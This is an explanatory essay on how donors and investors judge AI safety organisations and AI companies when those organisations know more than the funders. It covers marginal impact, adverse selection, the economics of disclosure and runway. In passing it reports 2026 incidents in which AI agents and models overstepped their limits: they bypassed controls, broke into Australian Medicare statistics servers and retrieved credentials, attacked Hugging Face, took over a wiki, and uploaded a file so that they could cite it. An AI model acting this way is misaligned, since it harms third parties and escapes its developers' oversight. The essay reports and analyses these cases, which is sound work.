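# How outside funders assess the impact of AI developers when the developers know more

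## What outside funders try to find out about AI developers

An AI developer is a charitable or commercial organisation that builds artificial intelligence or does the technical research behind it. Its outside funders are the donors, grantmakers and mission-driven investors who supply money without running the organisation. Many care most about AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. These funders want to know whether funding a particular developer would do more good than the next best use of the same money. This is hard to judge for any charity and harder for an AI developer, partly because the people inside know much more than the funders, and partly because even they may be unsure that the work does more good than harm.

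### Counterfactual, average and marginal impact

A gift's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the funding and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff illustrate this in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* with a researcher called Alice, who wins a grant. Counting her papers overstates what the grant achieved. A funder has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the money had gone to someone else, or if Alice had taken up another project. If ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research, one of them might well have found her results anyway, and the grant perhaps brought them forward by a few months.

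Funders also substitute for one another. If a foundation would have covered Alice's salary, a small donor who pays it first frees up the foundation's money, and the real effect of the gift is whatever the foundation then does with that money.

Average impact is the value of everything an organisation does divided by everything it spends. Marginal impact is the value that the next gift adds, per dollar. If V(B) is the value of what the organisation does on a budget of B, the average impact is V(B)/B, and the marginal impact of a gift g is [V(B + g) − V(B)]/g. The two can differ widely. Suppose a safety lab spends $4 million a year on research that a donor values at $12 million, an average impact of $3 per dollar. The lab already has the money for that research, so a new gift of $500,000 would fund something else, which might be one more junior researcher or a larger cash reserve. If the donor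 values that addition at $250,000, the marginal impact is $0.50 per dollar, and a charity with a worse record but a better use for the money should get the gift.

A developer's average impact per dollar is easier to estimate than its marginal impact, because past output and budgets are often on record. For a new gift, the marginal impact matters, and it depends on the developer's plans, which an outsider usually learns from the developer.

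### Why the sign is in doubt

Funding an AI developer can do more harm than good, whereas with most charities the plausible bad outcome is that the money achieves little. The same work may make AI safer and also speed up the arrival of more capable and more dangerous systems. For example, a method that makes a model reliably follow instructions prevents some accidents, but it also improves the product, which attracts customers and competitors. Funders in the field call this unwanted side effect a "capabilities externality". Campos and Schiff recount that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports the AI safety community, closed one of its core programmes because of serious doubts about whether the programme had helped or hurt, given the opportunities it had created to speed up AI.

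The history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an organisation's impact is good or bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, under another name, to hasten the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it began working on the dangers of AGI instead, so donors with opposite aims could have funded the same charity a few years apart. Yudkowsky later introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first company with the stated mission of building AGI, to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. That introduction may have mattered more than much of what MIRI published, but it would not have appeared in MIRI's budget.

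Dario Amodei's years at OpenAI are a similar case. Campos and Schiff note that he led the safety team there for a time. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* cites people familiar with the matter who say he also pushed forward the language models that became ChatGPT. A donor to OpenAI in that period supported both the safety work and the development of those models.

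Funders who care about extreme risks therefore disagree about whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the company Amodei went on to co-found, are good for the world. Some think both firms take the risks far more seriously than competitors such as Meta. Others think the two are mainly to blame for the acceleration and doubt that their safety research makes up for it. The answer depends largely on whether somebody else would have built similar systems almost as soon, and on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. People who expect advanced language models to take over a large part of safety research tend to favour the companies' strategy, while those who expect that plan to fail or backfire would rather halt development until a technical solution is in sight.

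Two funders who disagree on that last question could read the same complete file on Anthropic and still disagree, so better information would settle only part of the dispute. Funders can resolve the rest only slowly through experience. Campos and Schiff contrast the field with environmentalism, where a funder can measure water quality or carbon emissions. An extinction happens at most once, and if none happens, it is very hard to tell which grant helped prevent it.

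### Who the funders are and what they decide

Individual donors sustained the field in its early years, when MIRI depended on gifts from a small group of private backers. Foundations have professional staff who investigate grants. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest foundation in this field; Campos and Schiff put its cumulative grants for the field at $330 million by 2023. Specialist grantmaking funds, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, take money from donors and let people who follow the research closely choose the recipients. Mission-driven investors buy shares in companies and hope to influence them, or at least to hold shares that someone less careful would otherwise own.

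Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, is the best-documented investor of this kind. He put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, and told Semafor that his aim was to "displace money that doesn't care". He led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million. *Anthropic*, a reference page on the EA Forum, a discussion site about evidence-based giving, lists the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other participants.

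The displacement argument is that if Anthropic would have raised the same sum elsewhere, Tallinn's purchase changed who owned the shares but hardly changed what the company could spend. The purchase then did little harm, but also little good unless the owner uses the position, for example to press for caution or to give the profits to safety work. (The dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant of $30 million to OpenAI centred on the same point.) Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic because another competitor might speed up the race. In 2023, after the AI labs he had funded declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause, he said that "Plan A failed". He still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, but was unsure whether it, or anyone, should be doing the work. Even if a developer is the best of its kind, a funder may be wrong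 to help it grow.

A donor can give with or without conditions, or decline. An investor can buy newly issued shares, which puts cash into the company, or buy shares from an existing holder, which does not, and must later decide whether to hold or sell. Both donors and investors can ask for influence, such as a say in who sits on the board. For many funders, the real alternative to funding a developer is funding someone else, such as a university group or an outside auditor.

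### What the developer knows and the funder does not

Information asymmetry means that one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. Campos and Schiff list what a strategist would want to know before calling an AI company beneficial or harmful: the likely technical path of AI, the quality of the company's safety research, how much its employees care about risk, its leaders' true intentions, and whether industry motives are likely to capture the company or its regulators. The asymmetry applies to only some of these. Leaders know their own intentions and staff know the culture they work in, while an outsider has to infer both. Nobody knows what path AI will take, although a company with an unreleased model has early evidence of the next step.

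Economists divide the trouble that asymmetry causes into adverse selection, which arises before the money changes hands, and moral hazard, which arises afterwards.

The standard account of adverse selection comes from Akerlof's article on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, judged it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, x, and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, and all cars sell at one price.

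Suppose the price is 1. Only owners whose cars have a quality of 1 or less will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who therefore won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the better cars leave the market, the average quality falls to 0.375, and the average car is worth only about 0.56 to a buyer. At any price p in this range, the average quality is p/2 and the value to a buyer is 3p/4, which is always less than p. No cars sell, although a buyer would have paid for each one if they could see its quality.

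The name comes from insurance. As premiums for older people rise, the people who still want a policy are increasingly those who expect to need it, so the insurer's customers become sicker on average.

For funders, adverse selection is the tendency of weaker candidates to be funded when a funder cannot tell them from stronger ones. The comparison with used cars is loose, because a good charity seldom turns down a grant for being too small, but its good researchers have other options. AI companies pay extremely high wages, so a funder who offers every applicant terms that suit the average one will tend to lose the best to industry. Early funders in this field had little evidence for judging people and teams, because the subject had no established degrees, no standard curriculum and few track records, and it is easy for any applicant to claim to care about safety.

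Akerlof adds that dishonesty does harm by driving out honest business as well as by cheating buyers. A charlatan who wins a grant by claiming to do important secret research wastes the money and makes donors warier of the next group whose secret research is real. One possible remedy in Akerlof's model is a merchant who can recognise and guarantee quality, and who can profit from the gap between what sellers would accept and what buyers would pay. Specialist funds and expert reviewers do something similar for donors, provided they can recognise quality.

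Moral hazard arises when a developer can act against a funder's wishes after being paid because the funder cannot see what it does. Akerlof mentions it only in a footnote, where he separates it from his own subject and credits Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care with emphasising it. A developer might accept a grant for safety research and let the same staff drift towards improving its products, or run its safety tests carelessly and report the results with confidence. A change that the funder can see but cannot prevent is a problem of control instead. For example, OpenAI set out to share its technology openly and later pulled back, partly out of concern about putting something so powerful in anyone's hands. A donor who had paid for openness could see the change but had no power to stop it, so closer monitoring would not have helped. Careful selection does not remove moral hazard,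 because an organisation can be excellent on the day of the grant and change afterwards.

### Why donors have relied on the nonprofit form

Donors faced these problems long before AI. In 1980, the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known account of how they dealt with them, and he called the difficulty contract failure. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* introduces the theory with the example of someone who pays for famine relief abroad, who does not receive the food and can hardly check that anyone did. A for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit may not distribute its surplus to owners (lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint), so its managers gain less from cheating, and donors have some reason to trust it.

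A donor to an AI developer is in a more extreme version of the same position. The intended beneficiaries are the public at large and future generations, who are less able than recipients of food aid to report that the promised benefit never arrived.

Hansmann applied the theory to customers as well as donors, and most of the criticism concerns customers. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* keeps contract failure as part of the rationale for charities that serve donors and drops it for the rest. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) is harsher. It argues that managers who cannot keep a surplus still have a reason to do poor work, which takes less effort as well as less money. It adds that an untrustworthy operator can adopt the nonprofit form as easily as an honest one, so the form cannot signal quality. The argument is about the sale of goods and services, but the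 point about signals seems to apply to donors too. For AI, the constraint has a further gap, because it limits what owners can take out but has no bearing on whether a sincere, hard-working staff is building something dangerous.

In *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund argue that a well-defined mission can stand in for shareholder oversight, because employees and other stakeholders can hold the organisation to it. They count OpenAI ("for now") and Anthropic among their examples of nonprofit enterprise, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. They also say the purpose must be clear and specific, yet it is hard to name a decision that OpenAI's stated purpose, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", plainly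 rules out.

### From charity to company

When OpenAI began in 2015, it was a charity that lived on donations, and a large donor could reasonably ask what it would do with the next million dollars. The leading developers no longer depend on donations. By 2023 Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy had granted to the entire field up to that year. Sales now exceed anything a donor could offer, and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity at the top of OpenAI's structure, is itself very rich. Another donation would add almost nothing to either company's budget.

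Funders still need to assess these companies to make other decisions. Early investors must decide whether to hold or sell their shares, and some must decide how to use their influence. Smaller organisations such as MIRI still depend on donations, so the original question still applies to them. What happens inside the companies also affects the value of grants made elsewhere. A grant to a university group for a line of safety research adds little if Anthropic's own staff already do that research well and publish it, but it may add a great deal if the company's work is thin or stays secret. The university group probably cannot tell the funder which is the case.

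## What developers keep private and what silence can tell a funder

A company that does little safety research may publish as few papers as one that does a great deal and keeps most of it secret. A funder has to know what developers usually withhold, and why, before it draws conclusions from a short publication record.

### What outsiders cannot see, and why

Much research is never published, and companies often keep theirs private as a trade secret. Economists call such information proprietary. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, an article on why managers release some facts and not others, defines it as information whose disclosure lowers the present value of the firm's cash flows. A training technique that a rival could copy is an obvious example, and safety research can produce such techniques when it also improves the product. Nonprofits have fewer rivals to fear and are more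 likely to worry about information hazards, which are true results whose publication could cause harm. MIRI has kept research private by default partly for this reason. A company can have both motives for withholding the same paper, and an outsider who hears only about the hazard can't tell how much the commercial motive mattered.

Some plans also fail once people know about them. *Should every strategy be publicly intelligible?*, an essay about charities in general, describes an imaginary animal welfare group that wants to change laboratory practice from within. Its staff need scientists to see them as insiders, so they pay for experiments that harm animals, though less than the usual methods do. If the group explained this in public, the plan would fail. A donor who was told privately might know too little about academic life to see the point. A programme that looks bad could therefore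 be a secret plan, a plan too specialised for the donor to follow, or simply bad work. The essay mentions a real charity in this position and acknowledges that it has no good advice for donors who must tell the three apart. One reader replied that it is easier to judge a whole group of such organisations than any single one, which helps a donor choose a cause but not a recipient.

Developers also run models they never sell. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) relays the company's account that it had no plans to release this model, which ran without the full safeguards of its public products. A funder who had studied every public product would have learned nothing about it. Security and trade secrecy are good reasons to keep such a model private, but the public then depends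 on the company's description of how it behaves. After OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning that they did not reliably do what their developers intended.

The newsletter thezvi, which quotes that interview, also quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" (the processing capacity on which AI runs). The phrase includes no amount, and an outsider could not check one. Funders particularly want to know how much staff time and compute a developer gives to safety. The developer has reasons to keep these figures private, because rivals could infer its plans from them and a small number would embarrass it.

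Developers may also keep quiet about incidents because an admission could help someone sue them or put off customers. They can have a respectable motive too, because publicly describing a security hole before the owner has closed it helps the next intruder. The victim may also want silence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes a text message in which the security chief of Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the break-in "without mutual agreement".

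Funders hear least about a developer's staff. Organisations tend to tell donors about new hires far more readily than about departures, which an employer can decline to explain by citing privacy. Former employees may have signed agreements that limit what they can say. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* treats unauthorised disclosure by current staff to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct. Any company with real secrets needs such a rule. But the rule also stops a worried employee from telling an investor that half the safety team opposed a decision, so a lack of public dissent is weak evidence that the staff agree.

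### Whether to pay for secret work

Suppose a researcher tells a donor that her results are important but too dangerous to show anyone. If the donor pays, anyone can get money by making the same claim, including people who are doing no research. If the donor refuses, a researcher with a truly dangerous result learns that she can keep her job by revealing it.

The first danger is that the more generously a donor funds secret research, the more false claims it will attract. Suppose ten groups claim to do valuable secret research and each asks for $100,000. Four are genuine, and the donor would value each one's work at $300,000 if it could see it. Funding all ten is worthwhile, because it costs $1 million and buys research worth $1.2 million. Then five more groups hear about the funding and make the same claim, but have no valuable research. Funding all fifteen would cost $1.5 million for the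 same $1.2 million worth of research, so the donor should stop, even though the four genuine groups' work is as valuable as before.

Refusing to fund unpublished work has a drawback that those calculations leave out. A donor who funds only published work may never learn what that rule led researchers to publish. Openly supporting secret work doesn't solve the problem, because a public announcement that a group has found something hazardous gives other people a reason to look for it. The dilemma is worst for small research organisations that depend on donations, since a rich company can keep its results private and ignore the donor's rule.

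### The argument that silence means the worst

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that would resolve the funder's dilemma if it applied here. Suppose disclosure costs nothing and nobody can lie, so an organisation either reveals its true quality or reveals nothing. Suppose also that quality is evenly distributed from 0 to 1.

If organisations' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and all of them stay silent, a funder will value each at the average, 0.5. Any organisation worth more than 0.5 gains by disclosing, so it does. The silent ones now range from 0 to 0.5, so the funder marks them down to 0.25. Organisations between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by disclosing, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. Each round halves the figure, and this process, which economists call unravelling, stops only at 0.

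The result holds even when quality is unevenly spread. If the funder values silent organisations at anything above the minimum, only those worth less than that value will stay silent, so their average will be lower than the funder assumed. Only the minimum can therefore be right. Under these conditions, a funder could assume the worst of every silent organisation, and a charlatan would gain nothing by claiming to have secrets.

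Real firms keep a good deal private. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that one reason is the cost of disclosure, such as the loss from revealing a trade secret. Suppose disclosure costs an organisation 0.1 on the same scale. An organisation of quality 0.2 that discloses ends up with 0.1. If it stays silent along with everyone below it, the funder values the group at its average, which is also 0.1. So organisations better than 0.2 disclose and the others don't. Silence is still a bad sign, but a milder one than when disclosure costs nothing. At a cost of 0.5 nobody discloses, and a funder can infer nothing from silence.

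### When some organisations have to stay silent

Another explanation fits information hazards better. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price but cost the firm nothing to release, such as a forecast of annual earnings. His answer was that investors don't know whether the manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

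The same reasoning applies when some organisations have results but cannot release them because of a hazard, a court case or a promise to a partner. Let q be the share of organisations that cannot disclose, regardless of their quality. The others disclose if their quality is above some threshold t and otherwise stay silent.

The silent group then has two parts. Organisations that cannot disclose make up a share q of the whole field, and their average quality is 0.5. Organisations that could disclose but prefer not to make up a share (1 − q)t, and their average quality is t/2. A fair estimate of a silent organisation is the weighted average of the two:

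[q × 0.5 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

An organisation whose quality is exactly t does equally well either way, so this estimate must equal t. Setting the two equal gives (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √q / (1 + √q)

If a quarter of organisations cannot disclose (q = 0.25), the funder should value a silent organisation at t = 0.33, compared with an average of 0.5 for the whole field. If every organisation can disclose (q = 0), the estimate falls to 0, which is the unravelling result.

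When q is 0.25, half of all developers stay silent. A quarter of all developers cannot disclose, and another quarter (a third of the rest) could disclose but have something to hide. The first group is worth 0.5 on average and the second about 0.17, but the funder cannot tell them apart and values both at 0.33. The funder therefore undervalues the first group and overvalues the second by the same amount on average.

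| Share that cannot disclose (q) | Share that stays silent | Fair estimate of a silent organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The share of organisations that stay silent works out at √q, which is useful because a funder can count silent organisations more easily than it can learn how many have a good excuse. If a share s of the field is silent, the funder's estimate for a silent organisation is s/(1 + s). If nine in ten organisations publish their safety test results, the estimate for the tenth is about 0.09. If hardly anyone publishes a figure, such as compute spent on safety, one more refusal should barely change the funder's opinion.

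These numbers rest on strong assumptions. They assume that quality is evenly spread, that each organisation knows its own quality, and that the funder knows how quality is distributed across the field. They also assume that organisations care only about the funder's estimate, and that any disclosure is truthful and costs nothing. The most important assumption is that having a good reason for silence is unrelated to quality, which seems doubtful for AI developers. The strongest research may be the most hazardous to disclose. If the quarter that cannot disclose all came from the better half of the field, the fair estimate of a silent organisation would rise to 0.41. But poor safety practice leads to accidents and lawsuits, and lawyers then advise silence. If the same quarter all came from the worse half, the estimate would fall to 0.21. A funder should therefore consider whether an organisation's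 likely reason for silence is more common among strong developers or weak ones.

An organisation's public claims can also be false. In the discussion under *Should every strategy be publicly intelligible?*, the charity reviewer Vetted Causes accused the animal charity Sinergia of claiming credit for getting the pork producer Alibem to end surgical castration by 2023. Vetted Causes said that Alibem's own sustainability report dates the change to 2010. The essay's author would not judge that case but thought that false public statements might sometimes be acceptable in a charity's strategy. If an organisation holds that view, a funder can learn little more from its unchecked claims than from its silence. Vetted Causes could test Sinergia's claim only because Alibem had published a date for the change.

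Checking why a developer keeps a result secret can help a funder even if the funder never sees the result. If somebody trustworthy could certify which organisations cannot disclose, the funder would value those at 0.5, and unravelling would start again among the others. Partial knowledge also helps. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* models a firm for sale at auction and finds that the threshold for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has information. If a developer cites a hazard, a funder could ask who decided to withhold the result, when, and under which written policy. It could also ask whether the developer has ever released unflattering information that it could have withheld.

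### How late outsiders learned of the 2026 incidents

Silence about an incident often ends, and a funder can then measure how long it lasted. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had bypassed internal controls and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. The company then searched older records for other victims and found the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI had asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the site.

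The break-in happened on 18 June (19 June in Australia). Information Age found that OpenAI's security team had a record of it by 12 August, based on emails and text messages that an Australian minister released in November. On 10 September, the company emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. By the government's count, that was 84 days after the break-in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

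For up to 55 of those 84 days, OpenAI may not have known what its model had done, which would be a failure to monitor its own tests. For at least 29 days, it knew and did not tell the victim. During this second period, on 1 September, Altman, its chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. OpenAI was later criticised for not raising the break-in at that meeting, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which cites Guardian Australia. Altman may not have known about the break-in, since he may not have read the security team's record of it.

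The government also added some delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. The public learned of the break-in in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. A funder who relied on the news would have learned of the break-in more than three months after it happened.

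When OpenAI did disclose the incident, its first account was unreliable. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. By the end of the month, in the account that Gibson relays, the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, though it still reported that nobody's medical records were involved. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He told the hearing that the company had learned it is better to inform people even with partial information. The correction over credentials supports telling people early and also treating a first notice as provisional.

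Kwon's evidence also bears on what a funder can learn from talking to executives. A member of parliament asked him whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email to Services Australia. He did not think so but offered to check. According to HotNews.ro, Guardian Australia then reported that the legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, which people reviewed before sending. Kwon may have answered honestly, but a senior person in a large company can be frank with a funder and still be wrong about what happened in other departments.

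The German wiki case is plainer because OpenAI officials knew about it and decided not to disclose it, as Reuters reported in early September. OpenAI's agents had taken over the dormant site in the spring of 2026. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* summarises the company's explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may be a sincere reading of the rules. The European code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the wiki fits neither category cleanly. Still, OpenAI applied its own definition to its own conduct, and outsiders could dispute the result only after a journalist had found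 out. The company also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with reports on six earlier cases. Any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it needs little further work, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. More complex cases have no fixed deadline. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting a third party go on this "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". It also reports that the framework post did not appear to mention the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had known about for over a month.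 The firm deadlines therefore cover the milder cases, while reports of incidents with outside victims, which funders have most reason to want, may be delayed indefinitely. Some of that delay is justified because a victim needs time to fix the vulnerability, but that would not explain a delay in telling the victim.

Other developers were also slow. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, as companies that reported similar incidents months after the fact. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported at the time. In September, Google confirmed a breach that had occurred during a test in May. Both gaps were three months or more, but the dates alone don't show how much of that time each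 company knew about the incidents. To compare developers, a funder needs to know when each incident happened, when someone at the company noticed it, when the victim learned of it and when the public did.

A developer partly chooses how much it knows, so it may be to blame for its ignorance. One that never searches its test records will have no incidents to report and will look safer than one that searches thoroughly. Facebook faced a similar problem in 2021, when it got bad press from leaks of its own research into whether its products made users unhappy. It could have avoided those leaks by never doing the research. Funders who mark a developer down for every incident it reports reward developers that don't look, and a count of incidents alone is weak evidence of which developers are careless. OpenAI warned that its six reports were not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

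A funder would do better to ask how hard a developer has searched for problems. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, which suggests a serious effort. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is checking its agents' tests back to November 2025. In the oldest of OpenAI's six published cases, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. That case dates from October 2025, a month before the period being checked begins.

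## Judging an organisation from its publications and accounts

The simplest way to judge a developer is to compare what it has published with what it has spent. A funder needs no permission to do this, though it takes a lot of reading. One individual donor did it every year from 2016 to 2021. He had a background in institutional investment, wrote under a pseudonym, and compared his role to that of a securities analyst, or of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. His review for 2021 covers about 30 organisations that do AI safety research or support it.

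### Comparing a year's papers with a year's budget

He first collected papers that each organisation had released between December 2020 and November 2021, listing joint papers under the first author's organisation. He described each paper in a short paragraph, usually with an opinion, and called a handful excellent. He left out most public outreach because he could not tell whose efforts had raised interest in AI safety, and because he expected progress to come mainly from persuading AI researchers. He then judged the output against the budget without a formula.

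This gives a rough idea of average impact, but it favours some organisations over others. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group in Berkeley, published so much that he could review only a sample, whereas he would have covered all the work of an organisation with a single report. Judging by past output also favours older organisations, since the value of a new one lies almost entirely in the future. He accepted this and thought new organisations should get their money from people who know them well. Less expert donors could take over once there was a record to read, much as the public buys shares in a company only after venture capitalists have backed it.

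A lone reader also has limited expertise. This reader generally did not check the proofs in the papers, and he trusted researchers to report their simulations honestly. He thought technical papers were much more valuable than essays, but he found them harder to evaluate.

He also did not publish everything he thought. He believed the field's growth had brought in a lot of poor research, but he mostly followed the custom of ignoring it, partly because he disliked conflict. He missed good papers too, for lack of time. When a paper is absent from such a review, a donor therefore cannot tell whether the reviewer thought it was bad or never read it.

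A quick look at publications is enough to answer some questions. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship that funded AI doctorates for students who wanted to work on AI's long-term effects. The reviewer scanned the abstracts of papers by the fellows chosen in 2018 and 2019. More than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper that he considered highly relevant. Anyone could repeat that check in an afternoon. But the foundation had not meant the fellowship to be only about safety, so the count shows what the fellows worked on, but not whether the programme failed.

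### Runway

Past output doesn't tell a donor whether an organisation needs more money. For that, the reviewer estimated each organisation's runway, its cash and pledged funding divided by the coming year's budget. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, had about $600,000 and planned to spend about $350,000 in 2022:

$600,000 / $350,000 per year = 1.7 years

He was sceptical of charities that wanted much more than 18 months of runway. Some reserve is sensible, because a charity is expensive to rebuild if donors stop giving for a year. But money in the bank could do good elsewhere, and an organisation with large reserves no longer has to convince donors of its value.

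The formula's result depends heavily on the budget in the denominator, which the organisation sets itself. The table shows the result for four organisations from the 2021 review, first with the planned budget and then with the previous year's spending. AI Impacts studies how fast AI is likely to progress, and AI Safety Support coaches people who are new to the field.

| Organisation | Reserves | Spent in 2021 | Planned for 2022 | Runway on planned budget | Runway on 2021 spending |
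|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $600,000 | $415,000 | $350,000 | 1.7 years | 1.4 years |
| MIRI | $30 million | about $7.5 million | $6 million | 5.0 years | 4.0 years |
| AI Impacts | $340,000 | $240,000 | $650,000 | 0.5 years | 1.4 years |
| AI Safety Support | $440,000 | $170,000 | $650,000 | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |

(The review gives 5.2 years for MIRI, probably from less rounded figures.) AI Safety Support planned to grow almost fourfold, so it looks much needier than the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute on planned budgets but much safer on the previous year's spending. A donor to AI Safety Support would mostly have been paying for expansion, and would have wanted to know whether it was a good idea. An organisation can also make itself look needy by writing an ambitious budget, so a funder should calculate runway both ways.

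Reserves can also mislead. Rethink Priorities, a research consultancy, held about $5.5 million but put its runway at only 16 months, because it could not use restricted grants to run its operations. The Global Priorities Institute, part of Oxford University, told the reviewer that runway hardly applied to it, since it had to secure several years of funding for each employee in advance. The reviewer called his figures only suggestive, but a donor could still see from them that an organisation like MIRI did not urgently need another gift, without judging its research. MIRI had about five years of funding after some large cryptocurrency gifts and did not run a fundraiser that year.

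### Questions that an email can answer

To supplement the public record, the reviewer emailed the organisations a few simple questions, including whether anyone significant had joined or left. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute named one person who had joined and one who had left. The Global Priorities Institute named its new researchers and disclosed no departures. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), another Oxford group, told him nothing about arrivals or departures.

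Even a well-known departure can be hard to interpret. Most of OpenAI's safety team left around December 2020, most of them to found Anthropic. The reviewer did not find their stated reasons fully convincing, because he could not see why they couldn't have done the same safety work at OpenAI. A donor can't tell from a list of names and dates whether they left because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders or simply because they wanted to run their own company. The loss was serious either way, but distrust would have been stronger evidence about how OpenAI was run, so a donor would have wanted to know about it.

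In 2021 he also asked each organisation which other one it would most like to see funded. This is a clever question because people in a small field know a lot about each other's research and staff, and they don't benefit directly from praising another group. The Long-Term Future Fund was by far the most common answer. Vague answers, such as funding whatever seemed short of money, were a distant second.

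The poll has several weaknesses. Some of those asked may have hoped for a grant from the winner, though the reviewer thought any one organisation's share of an extra donation would be too small to matter much. People also tend to name well-known groups at the centre of their social circle. Some organisations declined to answer, and those on friendly terms with the reviewer were probably more willing to reply. He later thought he should have promised to publish the answers only in aggregate. A funder who repeats the poll could make that promise at the start and leave grantmakers off the list, so that nobody can vote for a group that might fund them.

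### The limits of public evidence

The reviewer relied on public evidence mainly because others could check it. He also thought it less biased than inside information, which in his view always favours the people one is close to. Funders who look for brilliant individuals risk paying those who talk well or know the right people, and a list of papers helps to correct that. But an outsider misses many relevant facts, and much of the field's discussion takes place in private documents that the reviewer could not read.

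Readers have even more reason to want evidence they can check because an evaluator may be withholding information too. By 2021 the reviewer had many conflicts of interest, and another ethical obligation prevented him from disclosing all of them. He told readers to assume that he might have a conflict over any organisation in the review. After that, readers could hardly rely on his private impressions, but they could still read the papers and redo the calculations.

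In several important cases there was too little to check. MIRI spent about $7.5 million in 2021 but kept most of its research private, so the reviewer had only one paper and a few online discussions and announcements to assess. He had given MIRI little credit for a secret research programme it began in 2017. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the programme had been a disappointment and was being wound down, and most of its engineers left. His low estimate turned out to be about right, but he would have made the same estimate if the research had been going well, because his method gave him no way to tell until MIRI announced the result.

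FHI published plenty but could not share its accounts. The reviewer had been very impressed by the institute's research, but he could not confidently estimate its budget or compare its output with its costs. Oxford had apparently banned it from fundraising, and he could not tell whether the ban came from a routine administrative dispute or from something that should worry a donor.

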